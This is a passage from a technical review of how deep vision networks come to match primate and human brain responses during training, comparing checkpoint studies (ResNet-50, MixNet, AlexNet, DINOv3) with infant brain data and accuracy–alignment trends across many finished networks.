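By the final epoch, block 3 matched V1 better than any other block. Someone who scored only the finished networks would therefore pair V1 with the third of four blocks, even though block 1 had matched V1 better after a single epoch. Partly for this reason, Scholte and colleagues think the correspondence of early layers to early brain responses, and of late layers to late ones, is easier to see over the whole of training than in finished networks.

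They don't explain why block 3 behaves differently. Block 4 is deeper and peaked earlier, so the reason can't simply be that deeper layers take longer to learn. One possible explanation is that block 4, which sits right before the classifier, changes most as the network learns to separate 1,000 labels. That would lower its RSA score even if the features that resemble the brain were still there.

The paper reports that only two of 144 data points showed a layer reaching its best alignment after full training. This count is weaker evidence than it seems, and weaker than the shapes of the curves. The total of 144 would fit 24 curves with six checkpoints each, in which case only 24 of the points come from the end of training. If the peaks were scattered at random over the six checkpoints, about four of the 24 curves would peak at the last one, which is not far above the two reported. The count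 also seems inconsistent with the description of the EEG results, in which at least three curves rise until the final epoch, so the researchers may have counted only some of the cases where a block ended at its highest score.

The study has other limits. It is a four-page conference paper on one architecture, and it reports averages without testing whether a peak at epoch 1 is reliably higher than later scores. It has no checkpoint within the first epoch, so it can't show whether the rise took a million images or a few thousand. It also has no fMRI data from object-selective cortex, where learning to recognise objects should matter most. It uses only RSA, so a decline could mean that the networks lost brain-like features or that those features came to make up a smaller share of each block's activity.

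### How the starting point depends on architecture

Gokce and Schrimpf (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, tracked alignment during training across a wider range of architectures, using a fitted measure. They mainly studied how alignment changes with the size of finished networks and their training sets.

They computed encoding scores for the brain areas on macaque recordings from the Brain-Score benchmark, using ten different splits of the images. The V4 and IT recordings are the ones described earlier. The V1 and V2 recordings are responses of about 100 neurons in each area to 315 images of textures.

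They also measured behavioural alignment, which is how closely a network's pattern of recognition errors matches that of primates. They trained a simple classifier on the network's features for 2,160 labelled images, then applied it to 240 new ones. The score is high if the classifier tends to confuse the same objects that primates do, such as a dog with a bear.

ResNets and EfficientNets, another family of convolutional networks, had fairly high neural alignment before any training. Vision transformers and ConvNeXt started much lower, but with enough training all four reached similar levels.

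Gokce and Schrimpf attribute the difference to architectural bias. Convolution already limits each unit in a ResNet's early layers to a small neighbourhood of the image, whereas a vision transformer has to learn from the training images which patches to combine. ConvNeXt complicates this account a little because it is also convolutional. However, its designers borrowed many features from vision transformers, and Gokce and Schrimpf classify both as having weaker built-in structure. Knowing whether a network uses convolution is therefore not enough to predict where its curve begins.

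The training recipes also differed. Gokce and Schrimpf trained most of the networks for 100 epochs with the same settings, but they trained ConvNeXt and the vision transformers with their designers' recipes. This can't affect the scores at epoch 0, but it could affect how quickly the networks catch up, since a recipe that raises the learning rate more gradually would delay both alignment and accuracy.

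Behavioural alignment started near zero in every architecture, including those with high neural alignment. An untrained ResNet thus contains information that helps predict neural responses, but hardly any that leads a classifier to make primate-like errors. Behavioural alignment is therefore a cleaner measure of what training adds, because architecture alone contributes almost nothing to it.

Gokce and Schrimpf used networks trained on the full dataset to choose which layer to compare with each brain area, then kept those layers for networks trained on less data. If they did the same for the checkpoints, the curves understate early alignment wherever a different layer matched better early in training. Their overall score averages alignment with the four brain areas and behavioural alignment. Behavioural alignment starts near zero, so the overall score rises more during training than the neural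 scores do. The separate curves for each brain area therefore show more clearly when neural alignment appears.

### Labels compared with self-supervision

Gokce and Schrimpf also trained ResNet-50 and ViT-S, a small vision transformer, in three ways. One was ordinary training with labels. The others were two self-supervised methods, which use no labels:

- SimCLR makes two altered versions of each photograph, for instance by cropping it and changing its colours. It trains the network to give the two versions similar outputs, and to give different photographs different outputs.
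- DINO trains a network to match the output of a slowly changing copy of itself when the two receive different crops of the same photograph.

For ResNet-50, the alignment curves were fairly similar whether the network was trained with labels, SimCLR or DINO. When trained with labels, ViT-S needed many more steps to reach a given level of alignment than it did with SimCLR or DINO. Both networks ended at about the same level under all three methods.

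The same vision transformer architecture becomes aligned faster with a different training signal, so the architecture alone doesn't cause the slow start. Gokce and Schrimpf suggest that self-supervised methods give richer feedback, which helps most when the architecture has little built-in structure. A label identifies only which of 1,000 categories a photograph belongs to, whereas SimCLR compares each photograph with many others.

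Comparing networks by training steps somewhat favours self-supervision. In each step, SimCLR processes two versions of every photograph and DINO usually processes more than two, so these networks process more image data per step than networks trained with labels. This could account for part of the apparent speed-up. The ResNet-50 result suggests that the effect isn't large in general, because the extra versions made little difference there.

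### Whether alignment comes before accuracy

If most alignment appears while accuracy is still low, a network might need alignment before it can become accurate, as Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) argue in *Alignment between Brains and AI*. They trained four sizes of MixNet, a compact convolutional network, on ImageNet and saved checkpoints at logarithmic intervals, so many came from early in training. They compared the checkpoints with fMRI responses from four people in the Natural Scenes Dataset, with nearly 25,000 responses per person.

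Their measure was centred kernel alignment (CKA), which resembles RSA in comparing two tables of image pairs without fitting a mapping. The first table contains the similarity between the network's responses to every pair of images:

$$K_{ij} = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert x_i - x_j \rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

Here $x_i$ is the network's response to image $i$. Two identical responses have a similarity of 1, and very different responses have a similarity close to 0. The width $\sigma$ sets how quickly similarity falls as the responses move apart. A second table, $L$, contains the similarities for a brain region. After subtracting the row and column averages from both tables, which gives $\tilde{K}$ and $\tilde{L}$, the score is

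$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{ij} \tilde{K}_{ij}\,\tilde{L}_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{ij} \tilde{K}_{ij}^2 \; \sum_{ij} \tilde{L}_{ij}^2}}$$

It is 1 if the two tables have the same pattern and close to 0 if their patterns are unrelated.

Shen and colleagues divided the cortex into 180 regions and each network into eight segments of equal depth. A network's overall score was its sixth segment's average score over the nine best-matching regions (the top 5%).

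Alignment reached about 85% of its maximum after 20% of the training samples, then rose more slowly until the end. Accuracy began to improve only after about 5% of training and climbed more gradually than alignment. Shen and colleagues conclude from this that alignment consistently comes before performance, and that brain-like representations may be a necessary step towards performance.

However, they don't give a single figure for the lag. They report when alignment was nearly complete and when accuracy started to improve, and the difference between those two times doesn't measure the lag because they mark different stages of progress. A proper estimate would compare when each curve reached the same milestone, such as half of its total gain.

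The 85% figure is also a share of the maximum score, not of the gain from training. For example, if an untrained MixNet already had 60% of the maximum, reaching 85% would be only about 63% of the gain. Accuracy starts near zero, because guessing among 1,000 categories is right only 0.1% of the time. Comparing both with their maximum therefore makes alignment seem to develop earlier than it would if both were measured from their starting points.

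A third problem is that accuracy is a coarse measure of learning. A photograph counts as correct only when the network ranks the right label above all 999 others. Suppose the network's features improve steadily from the first training step and alignment improves in proportion. The right label might move from 500th place to 20th without raising accuracy. Alignment would then rise before accuracy, even though both depend on the same features and neither causes the other. The training loss would be a fairer comparison because it depends on how much probability the network gives the right label.

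The delay before accuracy began to rise is also surprisingly long. Networks usually classify ImageNet photographs well above chance within the first epoch or two, but even in a 90-epoch run, 5% of training is 4.5 epochs. Some part of the training procedure, such as a slow increase in the learning rate, may have delayed the rise.

Shen and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.98 between alignment and accuracy over the training of MixNet-L, one of the larger versions. This suggests that the two rose more or less together, which fits poorly with the idea of a long lag between them. If alignment were almost complete while accuracy was still low, a plot of one against the other would bend sharply, and the correlation would be lower.

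If a network reaches most of its final alignment while it still classifies poorly, it doesn't need high accuracy to reach that level of alignment. But this lag can't show that networks need alignment to become accurate. To test that, researchers would have to change alignment directly. For instance, they could train one group of networks in a way that prevents them from becoming brain-like, and then see whether those networks learn the task more slowly.

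### When different layers come to match different areas

The studies described so far measured how closely a network aligns with the brain. In *Analysis based on neural representation of natural object surfaces*, Wagatsuma, Hidaka and Tamura (2022) instead asked which brain area each layer resembles, and whether this changes with training. They trained ten copies of AlexNet on ImageNet for 90 epochs and used RSA to compare them with the firing of single neurons in macaques (691 in V1, 494 in V4 and 294 in IT). The monkeys had viewed 64 close-up images of natural surfaces, including stones, bark, leaves, feathers and fur.

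After 90 epochs, the layers roughly followed the order of the ventral stream, although none matched IT best. The first two layers matched V1 best, and those from the third convolutional layer onwards matched V4 better than V1 or IT.

After a single epoch this order was missing. Every layer, including the deepest ones, matched V1 better than V4 or IT.

A layer can appear to match V4 partly because V4 and V1 respond similarly to many images. To separate the areas, Wagatsuma and colleagues computed partial correlations, which remove the part of a match that a second area could explain:

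$$r_{lx \cdot y} = \frac{r_{lx} - r_{xy}\, r_{ly}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{xy}^2)(1 - r_{ly}^2)}}$$

Here $l$ is the layer, $x$ the area of interest and $y$ the area to control for. In an invented example, a layer correlates at 0.5 with V4 and 0.4 with V1, and V4 and V1 correlate at 0.6. The layer's partial correlation with V4 is then about 0.35, so most of its match to V4 is independent of V1.

The partial correlations showed the same pattern. In the fully trained networks, the match to V4 that V1 could not explain grew stronger in deeper layers. In networks trained for one epoch, it levelled off after the first pooling layer, as if the deeper layers had added nothing specific to V4.

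The first layers matched the brain about equally well after one epoch and after 90. Wagatsuma and colleagues suggest that early layers develop first, perhaps by learning to detect edges, and that only then can later layers build V4-like features from them. This is plausible, but they didn't test an untrained network, so some of the match to V1 after one epoch may have been there before training. They tested only two points in training, so the ordering could have appeared at epoch 2 or at epoch 80.

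The scores were not corrected for noise, so comparing one area with another is risky. If the V1 recordings were more reliable than the others, every layer would tend to match V1 best. But differences in reliability can't explain the change over training, because the recordings stayed the same while the deeper layers switched from matching V1 best to matching V4 best. The lack of a match to IT is harder to interpret, because close-ups of bark and fur show no whole objects.

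### Where the studies agree and where they clash

The table shows what each group measured and found.

| Study | Networks | Measure | Early in training | Later in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scholte and colleagues | ResNet-50 | RSA | Most alignment present after 1–3 epochs | Mostly flat or falling, but block 3 keeps rising |
| Gokce and Schrimpf | Several families | Linear regression | High from the start in ResNets and EfficientNets, low in ConvNeXt and transformers | Similar levels in all |
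| Shen and colleagues | MixNet | CKA | About 85% of maximum after 20% of training | Slow rise until the end |
| Wagatsuma and colleagues | AlexNet | RSA | Every layer matches V1 best | Deeper layers match V4 best |

Scholte and colleagues and Shen and colleagues both found that alignment rises fastest near the start of training, then changes more slowly while accuracy is still well below its final level. Their timings differ considerably. One to three epochs is about 1% to 3% of a 90-epoch run, whereas 20% of that run is 18 epochs. "Early" could therefore mean a few million images or more than 20 million.

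The two studies also disagree about whether alignment keeps rising, which may be partly due to which layers they scored. Shen and colleagues took their overall score from the sixth of eight segments. In ResNet-50, that depth falls inside block 3, the only block where Scholte and colleagues saw alignment rise throughout training. The choice of layers can't be the whole explanation, though, because Shen and colleagues report a steady rise in all of MixNet's layers.

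The choice of brain areas probably matters as well. *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models* found that fully trained networks scored close to an untrained one in early human visual cortex, and that the untrained network matched macaque V1 best. In higher areas, training made a large difference. Leutenegger found a similar contrast within single training runs. Alignment fell most in V1, V2 and V3 and less in V4, while the match to object-selective cortex rose slightly, from −0.001 to 0.011. This is only weak support, because the networks were small and the changes depend partly on the analysis. Still, a score based on V1 is likely to look flat or falling where a score based on object-selective areas would rise. Shen and colleagues averaged over the nine regions that matched best, which hides any such difference.

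The studies also conflict over whether accuracy is related to alignment. Scholte and colleagues saw no clear relationship after the first epoch, while Shen and colleagues report a correlation of 0.98. Both findings could be true, because logarithmically spaced checkpoints put many of the data points in the early period, when accuracy and alignment are both rising steeply. Those points can produce a very high correlation even if the two are unrelated later. Gokce and colleagues find a similar pattern among finished supervised networks, where more accurate networks have higher alignment but with diminishing returns. Recalculating the MixNet correlation without the first 20% of training would test whether the early checkpoints explain it.

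The results on the ordering of layers are harder to reconcile. Wagatsuma and colleagues found no brain-like order after one epoch, whereas Scholte and colleagues thought the order was clearer when they included early checkpoints. The two groups asked slightly different questions. Scholte and colleagues looked for the block and epoch that best matched each brain area, and Wagatsuma and colleagues looked for the area that best matched each layer. After one epoch, block 4 could match the scene area better than the other blocks do, but match V1 even better. The studies also used different pictures, and photographs of whole scenes give deep layers more to distinguish than close-ups of surfaces do.

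How widely these timings apply depends on architecture. Scholte and colleagues, Shen and colleagues and Wagatsuma and colleagues all used convolutional networks. If their networks started with high alignment, as the ResNets of Gokce and Schrimpf did, they had less left to gain and their alignment could level off sooner. A vision transformer trained on labels starts with lower alignment and takes longer to level off, so the finding that most alignment is reached after one to three epochs may hold for ResNet-50 but not for image classifiers in general.

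The effect of the choice of measure is the hardest to judge, because none of these four studies scored the same checkpoints with both RSA and regression. Scoring the existing ResNet-50 checkpoints with regression would take little work and would show whether the blocks with falling RSA scores had lost the features that predict brain activity.

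## Checkpoints of networks trained without labels, and the order in which brain areas are matched

The studies of labelled training do not show whether a network comes to match some brain areas sooner than others. Raugel and colleagues tested this across much of the cortex, from V1 to prefrontal areas, which take part in language, memory and planning. They used networks that learn without labels, so they could train on uncategorized images and vary the size of the network, the amount of training and the kind of image separately.

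### How DINOv3 learns and how its layers are compared with the brain

DINOv3 is a family of vision transformers from Meta, described in *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025). As in the original DINO method, the network learns to give matching outputs for different crops of the same image, here two large and eight small. It also learns to predict the features of hidden patches. The largest version has 6.7 billion weights, and the training set holds about 1.7 billion images, mostly from public Instagram posts.

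Raugel and colleagues scored checkpoints of this largest network. They also trained smaller versions from scratch, four in different sizes and three on different kinds of image. They used fMRI from the eight people in the Natural Scenes Dataset and MEG from the four people who viewed THINGS pictures. Their analyses by brain area cover 15 regions.

They computed the encoding score, without correcting it for noise, and two scores that measure whether the network's layers follow the same order as the brain's stages of processing.

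For the spatial score, they took 22 layers of the network and found which one best predicts each brain region. If $R_{k,r}$ is the encoding score of layer $k$ for region $r$, and $d_r$ is the region's distance from V1 in millimetres, then

$$k^*_r = \arg\max_k R_{k,r}, \qquad \text{spatial score} = \text{corr}(d_r, k^*_r)$$

The score is positive if early layers best predict regions near V1 and late layers best predict regions far from it.

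The temporal score is similarly the correlation between the depth of each layer and the time at which it best predicts the MEG signal. Raugel and colleagues took this time to be the middle of the period in which the layer's predictions are within 5% of their peak.

After training, the temporal score was 0.96 (one figure caption gives 0.84), so later layers matched later brain activity almost without exception. The spatial score was only about 0.4, so distance from V1 accounts for roughly 15% of the variation in which layer fits a region best.

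Raugel and colleagues also compared trained and untrained versions of seven other networks, including convolutional networks and transformers trained with labels or captions. The trained versions consistently scored higher on all three measures. The researchers didn't follow these seven through training, so the timing results below come from DINOv3 unless another network is named.

### When the three scores rise

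The table gives the half-time of each score as a share of the DINOv3 run.

| Score | Before training | After training | Half-time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal | Negative, but not reliably so | 0.96 | 0.7% of the run |
| Encoding | 0.03 | 0.09 | 2% |
| Spatial | Negative | 0.4 | 4% |

The negative scores mean that the deepest layers of the untrained network tended to match the earliest and simplest brain responses. Cichy and colleagues found the same reversal in their untrained network.

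The three half-times mark different amounts of learning, though all of them look very early. When the encoding score reached half of its final value, only a quarter of its gain from training had occurred. Half of that gain corresponds to a score of 0.06, and Raugel and colleagues don't report when the score reached that level.

The other two scores started below zero, so they had already made more than half of their gain by their half-times. The effect can be large, as in a variant of the spatial score where Raugel and colleagues replaced distance from V1 with each region's place on a map that runs from sensory areas to areas that combine many kinds of information. That score rose from −0.32 to 0.13, a gain of 0.45. At half its final value, 0.065, it would have made 0.385 of that gain, or 86%.

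Raugel and colleagues list the order of the three scores among their unexpected results. Some of this order may come from the definition of the half-time. Using half of the learned gain instead would make the encoding score later and the other two earlier, so the encoding score could well be the last of the three. The temporal score would still come before the encoding score, by a wider margin.

### How many images 2% of the run represents

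The encoding score's half-time was about 200,000 training steps of 4,096 images each, which makes about 800 million images, or some 600 epochs of ImageNet. *Growing to See* (2026) describes a public recipe for training DINOv3 on ImageNet that takes about a third as many epochs (200). The large network made a quarter of its gain over those 800 million images, whereas Scholte and colleagues' ResNet-50 networks had most of their alignment after one to three epochs.

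There is some doubt about these figures, because 200,000 steps is 2% of the run only if the run had 10 million steps. Raugel and colleagues give that number, but Siméoni and colleagues describe a main training phase of 1 million steps, followed by a refinement phase. If the percentages refer to a run of 1 million steps, every half-time comes ten times sooner:

| Score | Half-time | ImageNet epochs, if the run had 10 million steps | ImageNet epochs, if it had 1 million |
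|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal | 0.7% | 220 | 22 |
| Encoding | 2% | 640 | 64 |
| Spatial | 4% | 1,280 | 128 |

An earlier version of the study, *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models* (2025), doesn't settle the matter. There, Raugel and colleagues equate the same 2% and 800 million images with 100,000 steps, but 100,000 steps of 4,096 images each would total only about 410 million images.

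Even 64 epochs is far more than Scholte and colleagues' networks needed, so DINOv3's alignment is early only relative to its very long training run. The length of that run is also somewhat arbitrary, because Siméoni and colleagues didn't fix an end point in advance. They kept the learning rate constant after a short warm-up so they could keep training as long as the results improved.

DINOv3 may have been slow to align because Raugel and colleagues averaged over much more of the cortex, including areas that the network matched late. The lack of labels is probably not the reason, since a small vision transformer in Gokce and Schrimpf's experiments aligned in fewer steps with self-supervised training than with labels.

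The number of steps also affects whether alignment came before accuracy in this run. Siméoni and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the network's features and found that its accuracy rose throughout training. But accuracy was already high after 200,000 steps. In a separate, shorter run of that length on the same mixture of images, the classifier named 87.2% of ImageNet photographs correctly. If the encoding score's half-time is at 200,000 steps, DINOv3 was already very good at recognising objects when it had made only a quarter of its gain in alignment. That would be the reverse of what Shen and colleagues reported for MixNet. If the half-time is at 20,000 steps, accuracy would have been lower and the comparison much less clear.

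Accuracy is also only one kind of skill. Siméoni and colleagues found that the network's features became less useful for segmentation, which means marking out the objects in an image, after about 200,000 steps. In the largest network, segmentation performance eventually fell below its early level. A later refinement phase reversed the decline, but until then more training made the network better at one visual task and worse at another. Whether alignment rises with skill could therefore depend on which task the researcher uses to measure skill.

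### Early visual areas first, prefrontal areas last

Raugel and colleagues next used the network's last layer at every checkpoint to compute each brain region's half-time, the point in training when its encoding score reached half of its final value. Half-times were shortest in low-level areas such as V1 and V2 and longest in prefrontal areas. Across regions, half-time correlated at 0.91 with distance from V1.

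The MEG results had a similar order. The network needed less training to match brain activity in the first 200 milliseconds after a picture appeared than to match activity after 1.5 seconds. The correlation between half-time and the timing of the brain activity was 0.84.

This suggests that the last layer first becomes useful for predicting simple visual responses and later for more abstract ones. Wagatsuma and colleagues saw something similar in AlexNet, where the deeper layers matched V1 best after one epoch and V4 best after 90.

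However, Raugel and colleagues define a region's half-time as the point in training when its score reaches half of its final value, and this definition could produce part of the order by itself. If the untrained network already has 40% of its final score in V1 but starts from zero in a prefrontal area, and the two scores then complete their gains at the same pace, V1 reaches half of its final score after a sixth of its gain, while the prefrontal area has to make half of its gain. V1 would appear to come first even though the network was learning to match both areas equally fast. This is a realistic worry because untrained networks often do fairly well in early visual areas. Raugel and colleagues could check it with the scores they already have, by recalculating each half-time as the point when a region has made half of its gain over the untrained network.

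Evidence from a different kind of network makes it less likely that the order is only an artefact. In *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026) trained a vision transformer on 868 hours of video from cameras worn by 34 young children. The network receives one frame of a video and a tenth of the patches from another frame up to half a second later, and predicts the rest of the second frame. Aw and colleagues used ridge regression to compare nine checkpoints with the Natural Scenes Dataset and recordings from macaques.

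The encoding score for V1 came close to its noise ceiling early in training, while the scores for higher areas improved more gradually. The V1 score also rose more steeply, which a high starting point can't explain. But a noise-corrected score can't meaningfully rise above 1, so the measure would miss any later improvement in V1. By the end of training, the smaller of the two networks had a corrected score of 1.04 in human V1 and 0.99 in high-level ventral areas.

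The order from early to late areas doesn't hold in every study. In Scholte and colleagues' ResNet-50 networks, the best match to the scene area came after one epoch and the best match to V4 after nine, although V4 is the earlier area. Scholte and colleagues measured when RSA scores peaked, whereas Raugel and colleagues measured when encoding scores reached half of their final value. The two results therefore don't directly conflict, but the order could depend on the measure or on the type of network.

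The prefrontal results also need careful interpretation, because people in the Natural Scenes Dataset had to say whether they had seen each photograph before, so some of their prefrontal activity may reflect memory and decisions. According to Raugel and colleagues, the MEG responses after 1.5 seconds came after the picture had disappeared. A network that processes one still image has no memory of earlier ones, so it can predict such activity only to the extent that the activity depends on the content of the picture.

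### Network size and the kind of image

Larger networks matched the brain slightly better. The final encoding scores were 0.096, 0.101, 0.105 and 0.107 for networks with 21 million, 86 million, 300 million and 1.1 billion weights. The largest had about 50 times as many weights as the smallest, but its score was only 11% higher. Size mattered more in prefrontal areas than in V1 and V2, where only the smallest networks scored lower. Larger networks also seemed to align sooner.

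The 6.7-billion-weight network doesn't fit this trend. Its final score of about 0.09 was lower than that of the smallest network in the comparison. Raugel and colleagues don't comment on this. The two analyses may have averaged over different layers or voxels, so it is safest to compare network sizes only within the group of four.

Raugel and colleagues trained three copies of the 300-million-weight network, each on 10 million images of a different kind. The first copy was trained on the usual mixture of everyday photographs, the second on satellite images and the third on microscope images of cells. Training raised all three scores for every copy, so a network can become more brain-like without training on images of everyday objects. It may be enough to learn about edges, textures and other patterns that very different images share.

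The network trained on everyday photographs still had the highest scores in every region studied, including V1, so its advantage isn't limited to areas that respond to whole objects. Raugel and colleagues suggest that human brains, too, have learned from scenes like these rather than from satellite or microscope images.

They acknowledge a simpler possible explanation. The people in the scanner were looking at everyday photographs, and this was the only one of the three networks trained on that kind of image. The other two may have scored lower because the test pictures were unlike their training images. Recording brain responses to satellite images would help to separate the explanations. If the satellite-trained network predicted those responses best, the similarity between training and test images would be the likelier cause.

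### Whether training resembles infant development

Raugel and colleagues suggest that the order in which DINOv3 matches brain areas during training may reflect how the human cortex develops. Sensory areas mature early, while the association areas that combine information, including the prefrontal cortex, keep developing through the first two decades of life.

They support this by comparing the half-times with four maps of the cortex:

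| Property of the region | Correlation with half-time |
|---|---|
| Growth in surface area from infancy to adulthood | 0.88 |
| Thickness of the cortex | 0.77 |
| Slowness of the region's own activity | 0.71 |
| Amount of myelin, the insulation that speeds up nerve signals | −0.85 |

The regions that the network matched last were therefore those that grow most after birth, are thicker, change their activity more slowly and contain less myelin.

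These correlations are high, but they aren't four independent pieces of evidence, because all four properties tend to change together from the back of the brain to the front. Anything else that follows the same gradient would correlate with them too. The number of regions is also small. Raugel and colleagues report a p-value of 0.022 for the correlation of 0.71, which is consistent with about ten regions.

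As Raugel and colleagues point out, straight-line distance from V1 is also a rough guide to a region's place in the processing hierarchy. Two regions equally far from V1 can do very different work. When they instead used the map that ranks regions from sensory areas to areas that combine information, the final spatial score was 0.13, compared with 0.4 for distance. The score still rose a lot during training, so the order of the layers did become more brain-like, but how closely it matched the brain's order by the end depends on which measure is used.

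The brain recordings came from adults, so the half-times can't show when each area's responses mature in a child.

### What infants' brains show

Evidence from infant recordings is mixed. Xie, Hoehl and colleagues (2022), in *Visual category representations in the infant brain*, found signs that simpler features come first, which supports the comparison. They recorded EEG while 40 infants aged six to eight months and 20 adults looked at pictures of toys, bodies, houses and faces, then used RSA to compare the responses with a convolutional network trained to recognise objects. Only the network's middle layers matched the infants significantly, while layers at every depth matched the adults. The features that infants shared with the network seemed to be a subset of those that adults shared with it.

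The adults saw each picture more often, which made their data less noisy, so a weak match to the deepest layers would have been easier to miss in the infants. EEG also can't show clearly which brain areas the signals came from.

In *Infants have rich visual categories in ventrotemporal cortex at 2 months of age*, O'Doherty, Dineen and colleagues (2026) used fMRI to scan awake infants while they looked at 36 pictures from 12 categories, such as cats, trees and shopping carts. The analysis included 101 infants at two months, 44 at nine months, and 17 adults.

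In two-month-old infants, high-level ventral visual cortex already responded differently to different categories, even after O'Doherty and colleagues controlled for the size, colour, elongation and compactness of the objects. Responses also distinguished animate from inanimate things, and their correlation with this distinction rose from 0.20 at two months to 0.55 at nine months and 0.66 in adults.

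The lateral object-selective cortex, on the side of the brain, developed later. It showed no organisation by category at two or nine months, although it does in adults. The usual account of the visual hierarchy places this region before the high-level ventral areas, so it should have shown categories before them if development moved strictly from early areas to late ones. Scanner noise is unlikely to explain the result, because signal quality in this region was similar to that in early visual cortex.

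Another measure from O'Doherty and colleagues fits the order in DINOv3 better. They correlated each region's pattern of responses in infants with the same region's pattern in adults. At two months the correlation was 0.79 in V1, 0.42 in the parahippocampal cortex (a ventral area further along the hierarchy) and 0.12 in the lateral object-selective cortex. V1 was therefore the most adult-like, as the comparison with DINOv3 would predict. But the higher areas had some of their adult organisation from the start, and it became more refined over the following months.

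The origin of that early organisation is an open question. O'Doherty and colleagues say that infants might learn it within two months, or that a biological mechanism might set it up before birth. If it is set up before birth, a network with random weights would be a poor model of a newborn's brain. The start of training would correspond to some point before birth, if it corresponded to anything, and the network would have to learn from images an organisation that infants are born with as a result of evolution.

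### Differences in what infants and networks see

DINOv3 also learns from far more varied images than an infant does. The photographs people post are usually sharp and well framed, and they come from a huge number of places. An infant sees the same few rooms and faces again and again, often blurred or partly hidden.

Aw and colleagues measured how much the training videos matter by training the same networks on different ones. V-JEPA2, a network that predicts the features of hidden parts of a video, matched the brain less well when it learned from the children's videos instead of its usual large collection. Its best encoding score fell by 3.4% in human V1 and by 16.2% in high-level ventral areas. The scores for the smaller version of Aw and colleagues' own network fell by only 2.9% and 4.1%. A child's visual experience can therefore be enough for a good match to higher areas, but this depends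 on how the network learns. The late alignment of higher areas in DINOv3 could also depend on the unusual set of images it was trained on.

Researchers could test this directly, because DINOv3's method also works on children's videos. *Scaling cross-situational word learning on children's naturalistic experiences* (2026) describes several DINOv3 networks trained from scratch on 9.7 million frames from the same collection of recordings. Comparing checkpoints of these networks with brain activity would show whether the order of areas stays the same when the training images are closer to what children see. But the recordings start at about five months of age, so they can't represent what the youngest infants in O'Doherty and colleagues' study had seen.

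The amount of data is hard to compare because a child doesn't see the world as separate images. Aw and colleagues assume that a young child is awake for ten hours a day. At one image per second, the child would need about 60 years to see 800 million images. At 30 frames per second, the rate of ordinary video, two years would be enough, but most of those frames would be almost identical to the ones before. If DINOv3's half-time came after only 82 million images, the range would be about two and a half months to six years. The comparison is too uncertain to show whether DINOv3 learns at a childlike pace.

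The way DINOv3 learns doesn't seem to follow the brain's hierarchy. *Misalignment Between Backpropagation and the Hierarchy of Brain Responses to Images* (2026) compares brain recordings with the activity that passes forward through DINOv3's layers and with the error signals that pass backward to adjust its weights. Forward activity in shallow layers matched early visual areas, and forward activity in deep layers matched higher areas. The backward signals also predicted brain activity, but without the same hierarchical order. A network could therefore end up with layers in a brain-like order after learning in a different way from the brain.

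O'Doherty and colleagues compared infants' brain responses with an untrained and a fully trained AlexNet, but didn't test any checkpoints in between. The trained network matched the infants better at every age. In early visual cortex, the infants' responses resembled the untrained network more than the adults' responses did, which hints that younger brains are closer to the start of training. If training resembles development, two-month-olds should match earlier checkpoints than nine-month-olds do, and adults should match the latest ones. The lateral object-selective cortex would be the most interesting place to test this because it develops out of order, but the two-month-olds' responses there were too inconsistent to compare with any network.

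## Accuracy and brain alignment across hundreds of finished networks

Checkpoint studies follow a few networks through training. Finished networks are much easier to collect, because researchers can download hundreds of them. Comparing their accuracy with their brain alignment shows whether more accurate networks match the brain better, and whether alignment levels off among the most accurate ones.

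### From a strong correlation to a reversed one

In *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex*, Yamins, Hong and colleagues (2014) recorded from 168 sites in macaque IT while the monkeys viewed 5,760 images of objects on random natural backgrounds. They then built almost 6,000 small convolutional networks of one to three layers, each with 57 adjustable settings, such as the number of layers and the size of the region each unit took input from. They measured how well a linear classifier could sort the images into eight categories using each network's output, and how well a linear regression on the same output could predict the IT responses.

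Accuracy and the match to IT correlated at 0.55 among 2,016 networks with randomly chosen settings, and at 0.78 among 2,043 networks from a search for settings that improved accuracy. The best networks from this search predicted IT as well as the best from a search that selected directly for the match to IT.

But Yamins and colleagues didn't train the filters in these small networks. They drew the filter weights at random, and their search changed only the settings, including the range from which the weights came. The correlation is therefore evidence that architectures suited to recognising objects tend to match IT, but it can't show that a network comes to match IT better as it learns.

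Yamins and colleagues also built a larger, more accurate network, which accounted for 48.5% of the explainable variance in IT, nearly twice as much as the best earlier model. They also tested an imaginary observer that knew the category of every image. It predicted IT better than chance but significantly worse than the network did. Perfect accuracy is not enough for a good match, because IT responses contain a lot of information besides the category.

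*Brain-Score* (Schrimpf, Kubilius and colleagues, 2018) introduced the benchmark of that name and found that more accurate networks generally scored higher on it, but that the correlation weakened at about 70% accuracy on ImageNet. Some small networks also scored higher than many of the most accurate ones.

Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues (2023), in *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models*, reported that the relation between accuracy and brain alignment had reversed. They scored 135 networks, including convolutional networks, transformers, self-supervised networks and networks trained on far more than ImageNet. The brain data came from two monkeys that each saw 14 natural images at many positions, which let the researchers map the parts of an image that made IT neurons respond. Networks that were more accurate on ImageNet tended to predict these maps less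 well.

One comparison in the paper is less dramatic than this summary, because a small ConvNeXt with 74.3% accuracy predicted the neurons about as well as a very large ResNet with 84.9%. Linsley and colleagues describe the wider pattern as a boundary, where the best match any network achieves gets worse as accuracy rises. Such a boundary depends on the few best-matching networks at each level of accuracy, and on how many networks there are at that level.

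The recordings are also limited because the neurons came from parts of IT that respond strongly to faces, and ImageNet has no category for faces. Linsley and colleagues respond that 104 networks showed the same trade-off on three other sets of IT recordings from the Brain-Score website. This makes it less likely that the result is specific to face-selective neurons.

The cause of the trade-off is harder to identify because the most accurate published networks also tend to be newer, larger and deeper, and they often learned from more data. Any of these differences could affect the match to IT.

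### Scaling curves from controlled training

To separate these factors, Gokce and Schrimpf trained more than 600 networks themselves. They varied the size of the networks, for instance by making a ResNet-18 anywhere from one sixteenth to four times its usual width. They also varied the amount of training data, from a single image per category to all of ImageNet or EcoSet, a collection of over 1.5 million images in 565 everyday categories. Then they fitted curves that relate alignment to the amount of computation used in training:

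$$S = E - A\,C^{-\alpha}$$

Here $S$ is the alignment score and $C$ is the number of arithmetic operations in training, divided by $10^{13}$. $E$ is the plateau that the score approaches as training grows, and $\alpha$ sets how quickly it gets there. The fitted curves were

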